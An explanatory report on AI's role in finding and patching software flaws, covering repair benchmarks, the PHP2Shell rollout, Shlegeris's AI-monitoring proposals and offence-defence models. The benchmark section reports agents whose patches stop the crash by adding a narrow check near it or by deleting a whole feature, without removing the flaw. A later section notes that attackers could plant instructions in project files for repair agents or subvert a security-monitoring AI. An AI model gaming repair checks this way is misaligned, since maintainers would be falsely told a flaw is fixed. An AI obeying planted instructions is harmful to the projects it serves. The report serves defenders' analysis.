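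Much of the difference between the teams came from reliability rather than skill at repair. One of the programs, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space to build with all its tests, which probably caused the systems that came second and third to fail. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to deploy such systems, because ordinary engineering can prevent failures like running out of disk space.

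### How often the patches are right in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since that final, but they still stop an attack far more often than they remove the flaw behind it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair jobs in C and C++ programs. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash 97% of the time. But only 59% of the jobs passed when the researchers also fuzzed the patched programs to find variants of the attack and compared the programs' output with that of a correctly repaired version.

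In about half of the failed repairs that passed the original crash test, Codex had added a check near the point of the crash, much like the check on the router's settings page. Another agent stopped a crash in a network tool by deleting the whole feature that contained it. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 a job, Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

The 59% is probably too low for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues picked cases in which the cause lies far from where the program crashes. But Le and colleagues found a similar gap on 112 historical bugs that they did not select this way. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model the team tried, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases and passed the maintainers' own tests in about 61%. Those tests may be slightly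 too strict, since they can fail a safe patch that departs from the maintainers' design.

A patch that blocks the known attack but breaks part of a feature can still help, because many attackers only reuse exploits that somebody else has published, and even a shallow patch stops them. Le and colleagues argue that such a patch gives false assurance and is therefore "strictly worse than no fix at all", which goes too far. The harm comes when the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed and nobody looks at it again.

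In both of these tests the agent starts with a report of the flaw. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) instead planted new flaws in real open-source programs and told the agent only what the program does and what kind of attacker it faces. The agent had an hour for each of the 250 tasks to find and repair the flaws, and hidden exploits and tests then determined whether it had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, 67%, at $1.85 an attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 58% at $0.04 an attempt.

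With four attempts at each task, Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79% of them. This somewhat overstates how well the agent would do in practice, because a real defender would have to work out which of the four patches worked without hidden exploits to test them against. Combining different agents looks more promising, since the three best together solved 226 of the 250 tasks. All the agents had particular trouble with logins and with deciding which requests to trust, and even the best got less than 60% of these tasks right.

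AI succeeds much less often when a flaw is complicated. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious vulnerabilities from the spring of 2026, each of which needed changes in several places. Only 26% of the patches repaired the flaw cleanly. Another 20% repaired it but changed something else, and 54% left it open, added a new flaw, or both. Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was right.

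Some of the instructions in that study contained deliberate mistakes, as a hurried bug report might. Wrong guidance lowered the share of clean repairs to 15%, but correct guidance raised it only to 31%. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the same two models graded the patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed. This grading is the study's weak point, because a mistake shared by both models would go unnoticed. Six flaws are also too few to estimate a rate for complicated flaws in general, and 1Password says that results varied widely among them.

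Nobody has yet measured how often AI succeeds in repairing a representative sample of the flaws it is now finding. A reasonable guess is that a leading agent of late 2026 would fix a straightforward flaw on its first attempt two thirds of the time. That would save maintainers a lot of work, but it is far too unreliable for installing patches on millions of machines without review.

Companies that use AI to repair real software keep people in the process. Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that fuzzes its own patches, compares the program's behaviour before and after, and has another model criticise the changes. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers read every patch before sending it. They did not report how many patches the researchers rejected, so the 72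 fixes are weak evidence about its error rate. In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to business customers as a preview. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, it now runs exploits in a sealed-off test environment to confirm a flaw, then gives the customer's developers a tested fix to review.

Other programmes try to reduce the work of maintainers, who had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them by November. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* describes how OpenAI puts security engineers in touch with the maintainers of projects such as Python and curl. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) covers a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports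 for six projects, few enough for people to read them all.

### Removing whole kinds of flaw

In C, the programmer has to make sure that data fits into the memory reserved for it. In a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, the compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects many mistakes of this kind or adds checks that stop the program before it writes in the wrong place. If the router's software had been written in such a language, an overlong name might still have crashed the router, but an attacker could not have used it to take control.

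Google has the best-known evidence that memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities. Memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone software in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and their number fell too. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in these languages. It translated little of the old code, which became safer anyway as people found and fixed its flaws. This approach is cheap for a company that constantly writes new code, but it doesn't help a program that has hardly changed in 15 years.

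For such programs, AI could translate the existing C into Rust. DARPA's TRACTOR programme has researched this since 2024. Translation presents the same difficulty as patching, but on a larger scale. It has to preserve everything that users rely on, including untested and undocumented behaviour, and a programmer who knows the old program has to review thousands of changed lines instead of five. A translator can also introduce new logic errors while removing the memory errors.

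A less drastic option is to keep the C code and add safety checks to it. Popa and Flynn had CodeMender do this in parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers once used to break into iPhones without the owners touching anything. The agent adds notes to the source code that give the size of each piece of memory, and the compiler uses them to insert checks. When a note prevents the program from compiling or makes a test fail, the agent corrects it. Popa and Flynn say that these checks would have made the iPhone attack impossible, along with most similar attacks on the annotated code. The checks slow the program somewhat, and somebody still has to install the new version.

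Memory-safe languages leave many other flaws in place. The library plexus-utils is written in Java, which is memory-safe, but it still had a flaw caused by a missing slash. Rust would not have prevented the router's flaw either, because the programmer forgot to require a password on the settings page.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can in principle cover these flaws as well. Programmers state in logic what the program must do, for example that the router never runs a command for someone who hasn't logged in. They then write a proof that the code always satisfies this statement, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, the proof covers every possible input, so nobody can later find one that makes the code violate the statement.

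The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The core had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. Few companies could afford that for a router, let alone a browser with millions of lines. Most software in late 2026 still has no such proof, though people have verified some compilers and encryption libraries.

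Language models are better suited to writing proofs than patches. If a model makes a mistake in a proof, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model or read thousands of steps. No such checker exists for patches, which is why Zhang and colleagues needed a week of expert time. If proofs become easy enough to produce, a maintainer could ask for a patch together with a proof that it removes the flaw.

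But the checker only confirms that the code matches the statement. If the programmers forget to write down that the settings page needs a password, a program that leaves the page unprotected can pass. AI can help to draft these statements, but someone who knows the program's purpose has to decide what it should do. A proof also rests on assumptions about everything around the code, such as the processor, the compiler and any unverified software on the same machine. Attackers can look for a way in through any of these, or they can steal the owner's password and get into a router that is working exactly as specified.

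### Limiting what an intruder can do

Some measures make a break-in less harmful even if the flaw remains. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, the AI safety researcher Shlegeris (2024) proposed four that would be too laborious for people alone. The essay focuses on employees of an AI company who might steal or sabotage its models, since outside attackers often begin by impersonating an insider.

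- An AI reads each command that an employee types before it runs, and blocks the most suspicious ones.
- An AI carries out risky jobs on request, so that employees no longer need the powers that would let them do harm.
- An AI writes very detailed permissions, so that each person and program can do only what the job requires.
- An AI investigates every automatic alarm, including the many that staff have no time for.

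The proposal on permissions applies most directly to ordinary software flaws. The router's diagnostic tool only needs to contact an internet address. If the operating system blocked it from doing anything else, a command that an attacker added after the address would fail, even though the page still had the flaw. Linux already has a system for such rules, SELinux, which Android relies on. Shlegeris exaggerates in writing that people outside the military almost never use it because it is so annoying to set up, but writing good rules for one's own programs is slow. An AI could write a hundred lines of permissions, run the program, see what breaks and try again.

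Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether all this would radically reduce the overall risk. In the comments, one reader pointed out that an AI can only monitor what an organisation records, and that many organisations do not even log which internet addresses their machines look up, because there are too many lookups. The reader added that good permissions often require people to change how they work, which they resist. A better model removes neither the expense of logging nor this resistance. Another commenter warned that attackers would target the security AI itself. If they could trick or take over the system that reads every command and writes every log, they could use it to hide.

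Parts of the idea are easy to build. In February 2026, a post on the same forum presented aegish, a tool that uses a language model to screen commands and block malicious ones before they run. Screening every command costs a little money and adds a slight delay. This is practical for a company with administrators and logs, but the neglected router has neither.

### New flaws and false fixes

AI repairs old software, but it also writes a lot of new software. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports that changes made with AI tools contained 10.83 issues on average, compared with 6.45 in changes by people alone. The figures come from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review and so profits when people worry about such issues. Most of the issues are not vulnerabilities, and the comparison would be unfair if the AI-written changes were larger.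 But even if AI made no more mistakes per line than people do, it would add flaws faster because it writes more lines.

The obvious solution is to run a repair agent on each change before releasing it. An attempt costs four cents, which is affordable even for a hobby project, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that repair is now cheap enough to do routinely. It works best if the repair agent doesn't miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. The leading agents in their test solved noticeably different tasks, so a second company's model would probably catch some flaws that the first one misses.

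Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel small patches that each fixed a minor bug while setting up a vulnerability, to show that such patches could get past reviewers. The maintainers later banned the university from contributing. A real attack came to light in 2024. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years doing helpful work on xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, became one of its maintainers, and then added a hidden way in. An engineer at Microsoft discovered it because logins were taking half a second too long.

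A malicious patch of this kind could pass all four of the usual checks. It stops the old exploit, the project's tests still pass, harmless inputs produce the same output as before, and a search for variants of the old flaw won't find a new, unrelated one. The danger grows as maintainers receive more AI-written fixes than they can read, because an attacker can send a malicious patch in the same style as hundreds of good ones. Attackers could also hide instructions in a project's files, hoping a repair agent will follow them. Iranmanesh and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the projects they repaired were trustworthy, but a service open to everyone could not assume this.

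Maintainers can have an independent AI inspect each patch for anything the repair doesn't need. They can also insist on small patches, since a harmful change is easier to hide among 300 lines than in three. For the most sensitive code, they can require a second person to approve changes. These precautions slow repairs, but the delay is worthwhile for software that updates automatically, because a malicious patch would reach every machine as fast as a good one.

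## Why do machines stay open to attack after a fix exists?

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, published a free, urgent fix for two flaws that researchers call PHP2Shell. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* reports that among sites whose hosting company updates PHP for them, 96% showed the fix within two days. On cloud servers, where owners have to update PHP themselves, 13% showed it after two days and 23% after two weeks.

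### From release to the last machine

On an ordinary company server, someone first has to notice that the patch exists and that the company runs the software. Careful administrators then install the patch on a copy of the server and check that, for example, the web shop still takes orders. A manager has to approve the change, usually for a maintenance window, when the service is allowed to go down, often at night. Then the administrators install the patch, restart the software and check that it works. This caution is reasonable because patching can itself cause failures. IPinfo mentions that patching kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the US National Security Agency's internal network in November.

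Getting permission for an update can take longer than the technical work. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* notes that companies often refuse an interruption for an update. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, posted a warning on X about the PHP flaws, which the article describes as useful because engineers could show it to executives who had never heard of PHP.

An administrator can also install the patch and wrongly believe that the machine is safe. A server may have two copies of PHP, one for typed commands and one for web pages, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* warns that checking the first does not reveal the version of the second. The old code also keeps running until someone restarts PHP. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says confirming the repair was the hardest part for many teams, because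 scans from outside wrongly flagged some patched machines and missed some vulnerable ones.

Other machines never enter this process because their owners don't know the software is there. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, PHP runs inside firewalls, storage boxes and other appliances. The people who bought these did not install PHP themselves.

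Some owners know about a flaw and still can't fix it. Customers on shared hosting have to wait for their provider to install the fix. A hospital scanner typically runs software that its maker has tested and certified together with the hardware, so the hospital has to wait for the maker to approve a change. A factory may have to wait until it stops its production line, which may happen only once a year. If the maker of the hypothetical router had gone out of business before day 50, the owner would have had nothing to install on day 400.

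### What attackers learn from a patch

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program and study only what changed, a method called patch diffing. For the router, the comparison would reveal the two checks added to the diagnostic page, which nearly describe the exploit. The method also works on closed-source software, because tools can compare the compiled programs.

Many attackers used to wait until somebody published a working attack method, but AI can now help them derive one from the patch, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. CJ Moses, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, thinks this can take hours or even minutes. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. The first attacks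 came about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

Keeping quiet about what a patch fixes would not help much. Attackers can still compare the patched and unpatched versions to find the flaw, while owners who don't know the patch is urgent will leave it for the next maintenance window.

### How PHP2Shell unfolded

The first of the two PHP flaws appears when PHP runs out of memory while preparing to handle a visitor's request. PHP stops and leaves half-built data behind, which its clean-up code treats as complete. An attacker can exploit this with a carefully constructed request to run commands on the server without logging in. The second flaw lets data left over from one failed request corrupt a later one.

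Reports variously date the discovery to 2024, August 2026 and October 2026, because they refer to different events. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP project noticed signs of the memory problem, but nobody knew how to attack it. According to @IT, which draws on the project's own account, the developers could not agree on a repair, since each option threatened to break existing programs, require changes to extensions or make servers easier to crash. In August 2026 researchers with AI tools found a way to exploit the problem. The public learned of it in October, which is probably why Tom's Hardware places the discovery in the week of 19 October. (A consultant whom ITPro quotes gives 2004 for the original bug, apparently a slip for 2024.)

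The dates up to September in the following timeline come from @IT and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Most of the attack records come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Times are in UTC.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security company Calif starts auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the PHP Foundation's request |
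| 11 August | A Calif researcher reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company that Google owns, reports another way to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers leak online |
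| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys begin to record further attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes the fix too early, so attackers can study it |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch, a day ahead of schedule |
| 21 October, 14:45 | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts since the release |

With AI's help, Calif found a working attack in 12 days. Preparing the patch took another 71 days because it required major changes to the core of PHP, and that delay gave the information time to spread. Nobody knows how the person who attempted an attack on 17 October learned of the flaws. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* notes that none of the known leaks can explain it, because they all came later. It is unclear whether the attempt would have worked on a real site, but Amazon advises site owners to check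 their records back to that day, because even those who patched within minutes could already have had an intruder.

The attacks did much less damage than people had feared. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes decoys run by a laboratory in Delft, which had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Only 171 of those addresses were sending attack code rather than just probing. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China gained control of 25 real servers by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly into Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

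Millions of unpatched servers escaped harm largely because an attack has to fit the exact version and configuration of its target. This protection is fragile. The chief executive of Trail of Bits, a security company, says the company has an unpublished exploit that works on standard configurations, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built already generates a separate attack for each machine.

### Who installed the patch

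Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw about 42 million PHP services reporting a vulnerable version. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) describes a two-day surge of repairs, with roughly 4.3 million services updated on both 22 and 23 October. By the morning of 26 October, daily updates had dropped to about 346,000, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Four days later, 29.6 million services were still vulnerable. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half were still unpatched.

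Censys decides whether a server is vulnerable from the PHP version number it reports. Linux distributors often fix PHP without changing that number, so some of these machines were safe. The count can also miss vulnerable servers, because about 60% of PHP services hide their version. After the news broke, many administrators turned off version reporting, which makes a server harder to attack but also removes it from the statistics.

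Most of the servers that remained vulnerable had no easy update. About 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supports. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 only as source code, which users had to build themselves, and older versions got no fix. IT-Administrator counts only 8.8 million vulnerable services that could have switched to a ready-made release. IPinfo followed 265,141 sites on the unsupported versions, and 2.8% moved to a fixed release within two weeks. Owners of these sites may have to rewrite parts of them to update, because newer versions of PHP do not accept all of the old code.

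IPinfo's comparison of hosting companies and cloud owners covers only the supported versions, so it isolates fairly well the effect of who does the updating. It includes only sites that didn't yet show the fix on 22 October, which leaves out owners who acted within a day and may make cloud owners look slower than they were. But two thirds of the cloud sites were at least four releases behind before the emergency, so most of their owners had been ignoring updates for some time.

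Owners respond more to a deadline or an attack than to a patch. In October, Google announced that Chrome would soon stop trusting a certificate that many American universities relied on to identify their websites. Of 643 university addresses IPinfo checked, 568 relied on it on 21 October and 57 a week later. After attackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets, the number of Danfoss refrigeration control pages on the French internet fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month, because owners took them offline rather than updating them. When researchers then published six flaws in newer Danfoss controllers, the number barely changed.

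### What the patching statistics measure

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes figures on flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 to 43 days.

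Owners patch half of their machines in less than 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied for the report, and counts each flaw on each machine separately. Of these cases, 35% were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue. The median repair came nine days after detection. Verizon's figure of 43 days is higher, probably because an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has fixed the last affected machine.

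Abbasi found that companies closed more flaws than ever, but the number of catalogued flaws on their machines had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. About 9% remained open with no sign of repair. Owners had patched 12.1% of the total before the flaws entered the catalogue, down from 16.6% a year earlier. Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it profits from the conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit. But Abbasi says Verizon's report also raises the possibility of such a limit. Verizon's figures, as reported in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, show that the median number of catalogued flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

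Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that all this happened before the recent surge in the use of AI to find flaws. In October and November 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times IPinfo's 2025 average.

Across 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws had been open for more than 90 days (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Flaws that firms fix quickly are gone before the count, while neglected ones stay in it year after year, so these figures don't mean that firms take more than 90 days to fix nine in ten flaws.

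Attackers, meanwhile, are getting faster. According to Verizon's announcement, the time available to defenders is shrinking "from months to mere hours". In Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). That share covers only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority of all flaws. Time to exploitation is measured from disclosure, so it would be negative for a case like PHP2Shell, where the first attempt came four days before the patch.

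### How much faster patching would help

Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 43 days, a figure from Verizon. This is only an illustration, since Qualys's data show that patching starts faster. After *t* days, the share still vulnerable is 0.5 to the power of *t*/43. If AI cut the 43 days to one, the share would be 0.5 to the power of *t*.

| Machines still open after | 43-day half-life | One-day half-life |
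|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 day | 98% | 50% |
| 7 days | 89% | 0.8% |
| 28 days | 64% | practically none |

An attacker who needed a week to write an exploit would find almost every machine open to attack in one case and almost none in the other. But an attacker as fast as those who attacked WordPress would find about the same number open in both cases. Against such attackers, defenders need some protection in place before the patch becomes public.

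The calculation assumes that every unpatched machine has the same chance of being patched each day. In reality, the quick owners patch first, which leaves the machines that nobody looks after. If the cloud owners in IPinfo's data had kept up the pace of their first two days, 61% of their sites would have had the fix after two weeks instead of 23%. Faster patching by quick owners also doesn't help machines that never get a patch. If 9% of machines are never patched and the rest have a one-day half-life, 9.7% are still open after a week, twelve times the share in the table.

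### Ways to close the gap

Automatic updates have the best evidence, since nearly all of the hosting companies' customers got the fix without doing anything. AI could make automatic updates acceptable to more owners by testing each one on a copy of the service and restoring the old version if something fails. A faulty update could still reach many machines at once, so suppliers usually send each update to a small group first, which delays the fix for everyone else.

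Patching without a restart removes the need to schedule downtime. Linux, for example, can replace a faulty function in its core while the machine keeps running. The technique suits small changes better than a redesign like the PHP fix, after which administrators had to restart every PHP process. AI could help prepare more of these patches, but they would mainly benefit servers whose owners already patch.

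Filters can also block an attack before it reaches the machine. Cloudflare inspects traffic on its way to its customers' websites, and The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare's rules against the PHP attacks went live about nine hours before disclosure, even for customers who pay nothing. Defenders need this kind of head start in cases like the 90-minute row in the table. But IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* describes attackers altering their requests to get past such filters. AI can produce new variations of an attack as quickly as it can write new rules, so filtering gives defenders more time to patch but doesn't replace the patch.

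Runtime protection monitors a program on the machine and blocks actions the program doesn't need to perform, such as PHP opening a command line. It can work against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, and AI could investigate its alarms, as Shlegeris proposed. It is weaker against attacks that only read passwords from the server's memory, which the PHP flaws also allowed. Someone also has to install it, and a cheap router may not have enough memory to run it.

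The most drastic measure is to disconnect the machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners to consider this for any system they couldn't fix right away, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and the British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution. A website can be offline for a few days, but a hospital can't go that long without its patient records.

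AI may help most with old software by rewriting it. An agent could update a website from PHP 7.4 to a supported version and test it, leaving the owner with an afternoon of review instead of weeks of work. But Tom's Hardware notes that automatic tools for upgrading PHP code existed before modern AI, and millions of owners never used them. Making upgrades cheaper helps owners who have put them off because of the expense, but not those who have forgotten that their website exists.

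Devices that manufacturers no longer support need replacing, and AI does little to help with this because somebody has to pay for a new router and plug it in. Internet providers can replace the routers they rent out, and governments could subsidise other replacements. Governments could also require manufacturers to support their products for longer, but that would come too late for devices already in people's homes.

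### Machines that no voluntary method reaches

All of these remedies need the cooperation of somebody who controls the machine or its connection. Computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, quoted by Help Net Security on PHP2Shell, expects that many embedded installations will never get the patch and sees too many forgotten, unmaintained applications. Other hard cases include routers whose makers no longer exist, certified equipment that will never get an approved update, and machines whose owners know of the danger but refuse to act. An internet provider can filter such a machine's traffic or disconnect it, but can't repair it without accessing it, which raises the question of consent.

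Nobody knows how many machines this leaves open to attack. The 9% in Qualys's data is probably too low for the world as a whole, because the data come from organisations that scan their computers for flaws, which households and the owners of forgotten servers don't do. Even among organisations that scan, Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found more than half of the affected machines unrepaired in nearly every category of product.

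## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI will probably help attackers more at first and defenders more later, at least for software that somebody keeps up to date. Machines that never get patches are likely to become increasingly easy to attack. The hope that AI will eventually help defenders more rests mostly on a simple mathematical model from 2019. The data from 2026 show both sides getting faster, but not which has gained more.

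The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. Defenders are thought to have the advantage on land, where an old rule of thumb is that an invader needs about three times as many troops. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people commonly believe attackers have the advantage with computers, although scholars have never agreed on this. They also disagree on how to measure the balance. Estimates of what an attack costs vary by a factor of a million, and some scholars measure the damage done instead of the money spent.

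### What each side has in its favour

Attackers need only one way into a network, while its owner has to close them all. Attackers also choose the victim and the moment, and they lose little when an attempt fails. They can still benefit from an exploit that crashes nine servers and opens the tenth, but a patch that takes down one hospital in ten is a disaster. This difference matters for AI because models still fail often. An agent that succeeds two thirds of the time is very useful to an attacker but far too unreliable to repair systems when nobody checks its patches.

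Defenders can search the source code of their own programs for bugs before anyone else sees the new version. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's AI found a bug in it that human reviewers had missed, and the bug was fixed before the faulty version was released. A software maker can also protect all its users with one update, if they install it.

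An intruder who gets in still has to avoid detection. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The whole attack then stays hidden 35% of the time. If the owner uses AI to investigate every alarm, and this cuts the chance to 70% per step, the attack stays hidden only 3% of the time. But detection helps only if someone reacts before the attack is over. Murphy and Stone mention a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data many times faster than attackers did before AI.

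It can be true both that attackers need only one flaw and that they have to get past every defence, because people measure the balance between attack and defence at different scales. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales, ranging from a single system facing a threat up to the whole internet. A criminal who will take money from any company needs only one careless company among thousands, while a spy who wants one particular company's designs has to beat that company's defences. AI could easily help the criminal and make the spy's job harder.

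Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict from a paper by Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog, and considered how AI would change each of them. This produced 44 expected effects, some of them opposed, and no single answer. As Murphy and Stone summarise them, AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but it may also help them design products with fewer flaws. Lohn calls the assessments preliminary, and nobody can add up the effects without knowing how large each one is. The list is still a useful reminder that the answer depends on who is attacking whom, how capable the AI is and who has access to it.

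### A race to find 1,000 flaws

Most importantly for the proposal, AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, often with the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that programs built to detect vulnerabilities may also help attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their search effort by the same factor.

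In their model, attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws at random. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones they find that defenders have missed. If the software has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, attackers can use *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) flaws on average.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides search with effort *k*. Attackers find each flaw with probability 0.01*k* and defenders with probability 0.1*k*, so defenders always find ten times as many. The number of flaws that only attackers know is then 10*k*(1 − 0.1*k*).

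| Effort *k* | Attackers find | Defenders find | Only attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| 9 | 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 990 | about 1 |

Between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, the attackers' stock nearly triples, even though defenders keep their tenfold lead. At low effort the two searches rarely overlap, so most of the flaws attackers find are known only to them. As defenders get closer to finding all 1,000 flaws, attackers have a harder time finding any that defenders have missed. The attackers' stock peaks when defenders have found half of the flaws, and this holds for other ratios of effort unless attackers search more than twice as hard as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps along the border that a large one can fill.

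In the model, attackers also have to do more work as defenders find more flaws. With no defenders, an attacker who wants one private flaw has to find only one. Once defenders have found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker has to find ten to expect one that is still private. Once defenders have found 990, the attacker has to find 100. The first 900 discoveries and the next 90 therefore each multiply the attacker's work by ten.

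An average of one flaw that only attackers have found is still a lot, because attackers need only one. At *k* = 9.9, there is a 63% chance that attackers have found at least one flaw that defenders haven't. To push that chance below 10%, defenders have to find about 999 of the 1,000 flaws.

Nobody knows where real software is on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. The overlap between searches can help estimate the number. If one search finds 50 flaws and an independent one finds 40, with 20 in common, the program probably has about 100. In the spring of 2026, AI was still finding hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which people had been testing for two decades. Most software gets far less attention than Firefox, so it was probably still on the part of the curve where more searching helps attackers.

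### Without the simplifying assumptions

In practice, the two sides don't search independently. In the table, half of the 50 flaws that attackers find at *k* = 5 are also among the defenders' 500. If both sides use similar AI models, the overlap could be much larger. With an overlap of 90%, attackers would have five flaws that defenders had missed, instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe raised the possibility that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. This would favour defenders and could even cancel the attackers' early gains, but they judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

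PHP2Shell gives some evidence that similar tools find the same flaws, since Calif and OpenAI, both using OpenAI's tools, independently reported the same cause on the same day. But in 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers would seldom have found the flaws that defenders find, so finding them does little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a later RAND study of zero-days that supports his argument but doesn't settle it. Both the argument and the study date from when people did most of the searching. Even now, attackers can avoid the overlap by searching where defenders don't look, such as in the software of a router whose maker has gone out of business.

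The assumption of instant repair is much further from reality. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported. If defenders repair half of the flaws they find, the number that attackers can use becomes 10*k*(1 − 0.05*k*). This number keeps rising, from 9.5 at *k* = 1 to 37.5 at *k* = 5 and 50 at *k* = 10, when defenders have found every flaw. In this model, finding more flaws leaves defenders better off only if they also fix most of what they find.

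A machine that nobody patches is worse off still, because attackers can work out how to exploit a flaw from the published patch. They can use the flaws they found themselves and those defenders have announced. In the example, that gives them 109 flaws at *k* = 1, 525 at *k* = 5 and 991 at *k* = 9.9, if they manage to write an exploit for each. Searching for flaws therefore makes neglected machines more dangerous even as it makes maintained software safer. This is probably the best theoretical argument for finding some way to reach those machines, and it also weighs against using AI to search all the world's software without a plan for delivering the repairs.

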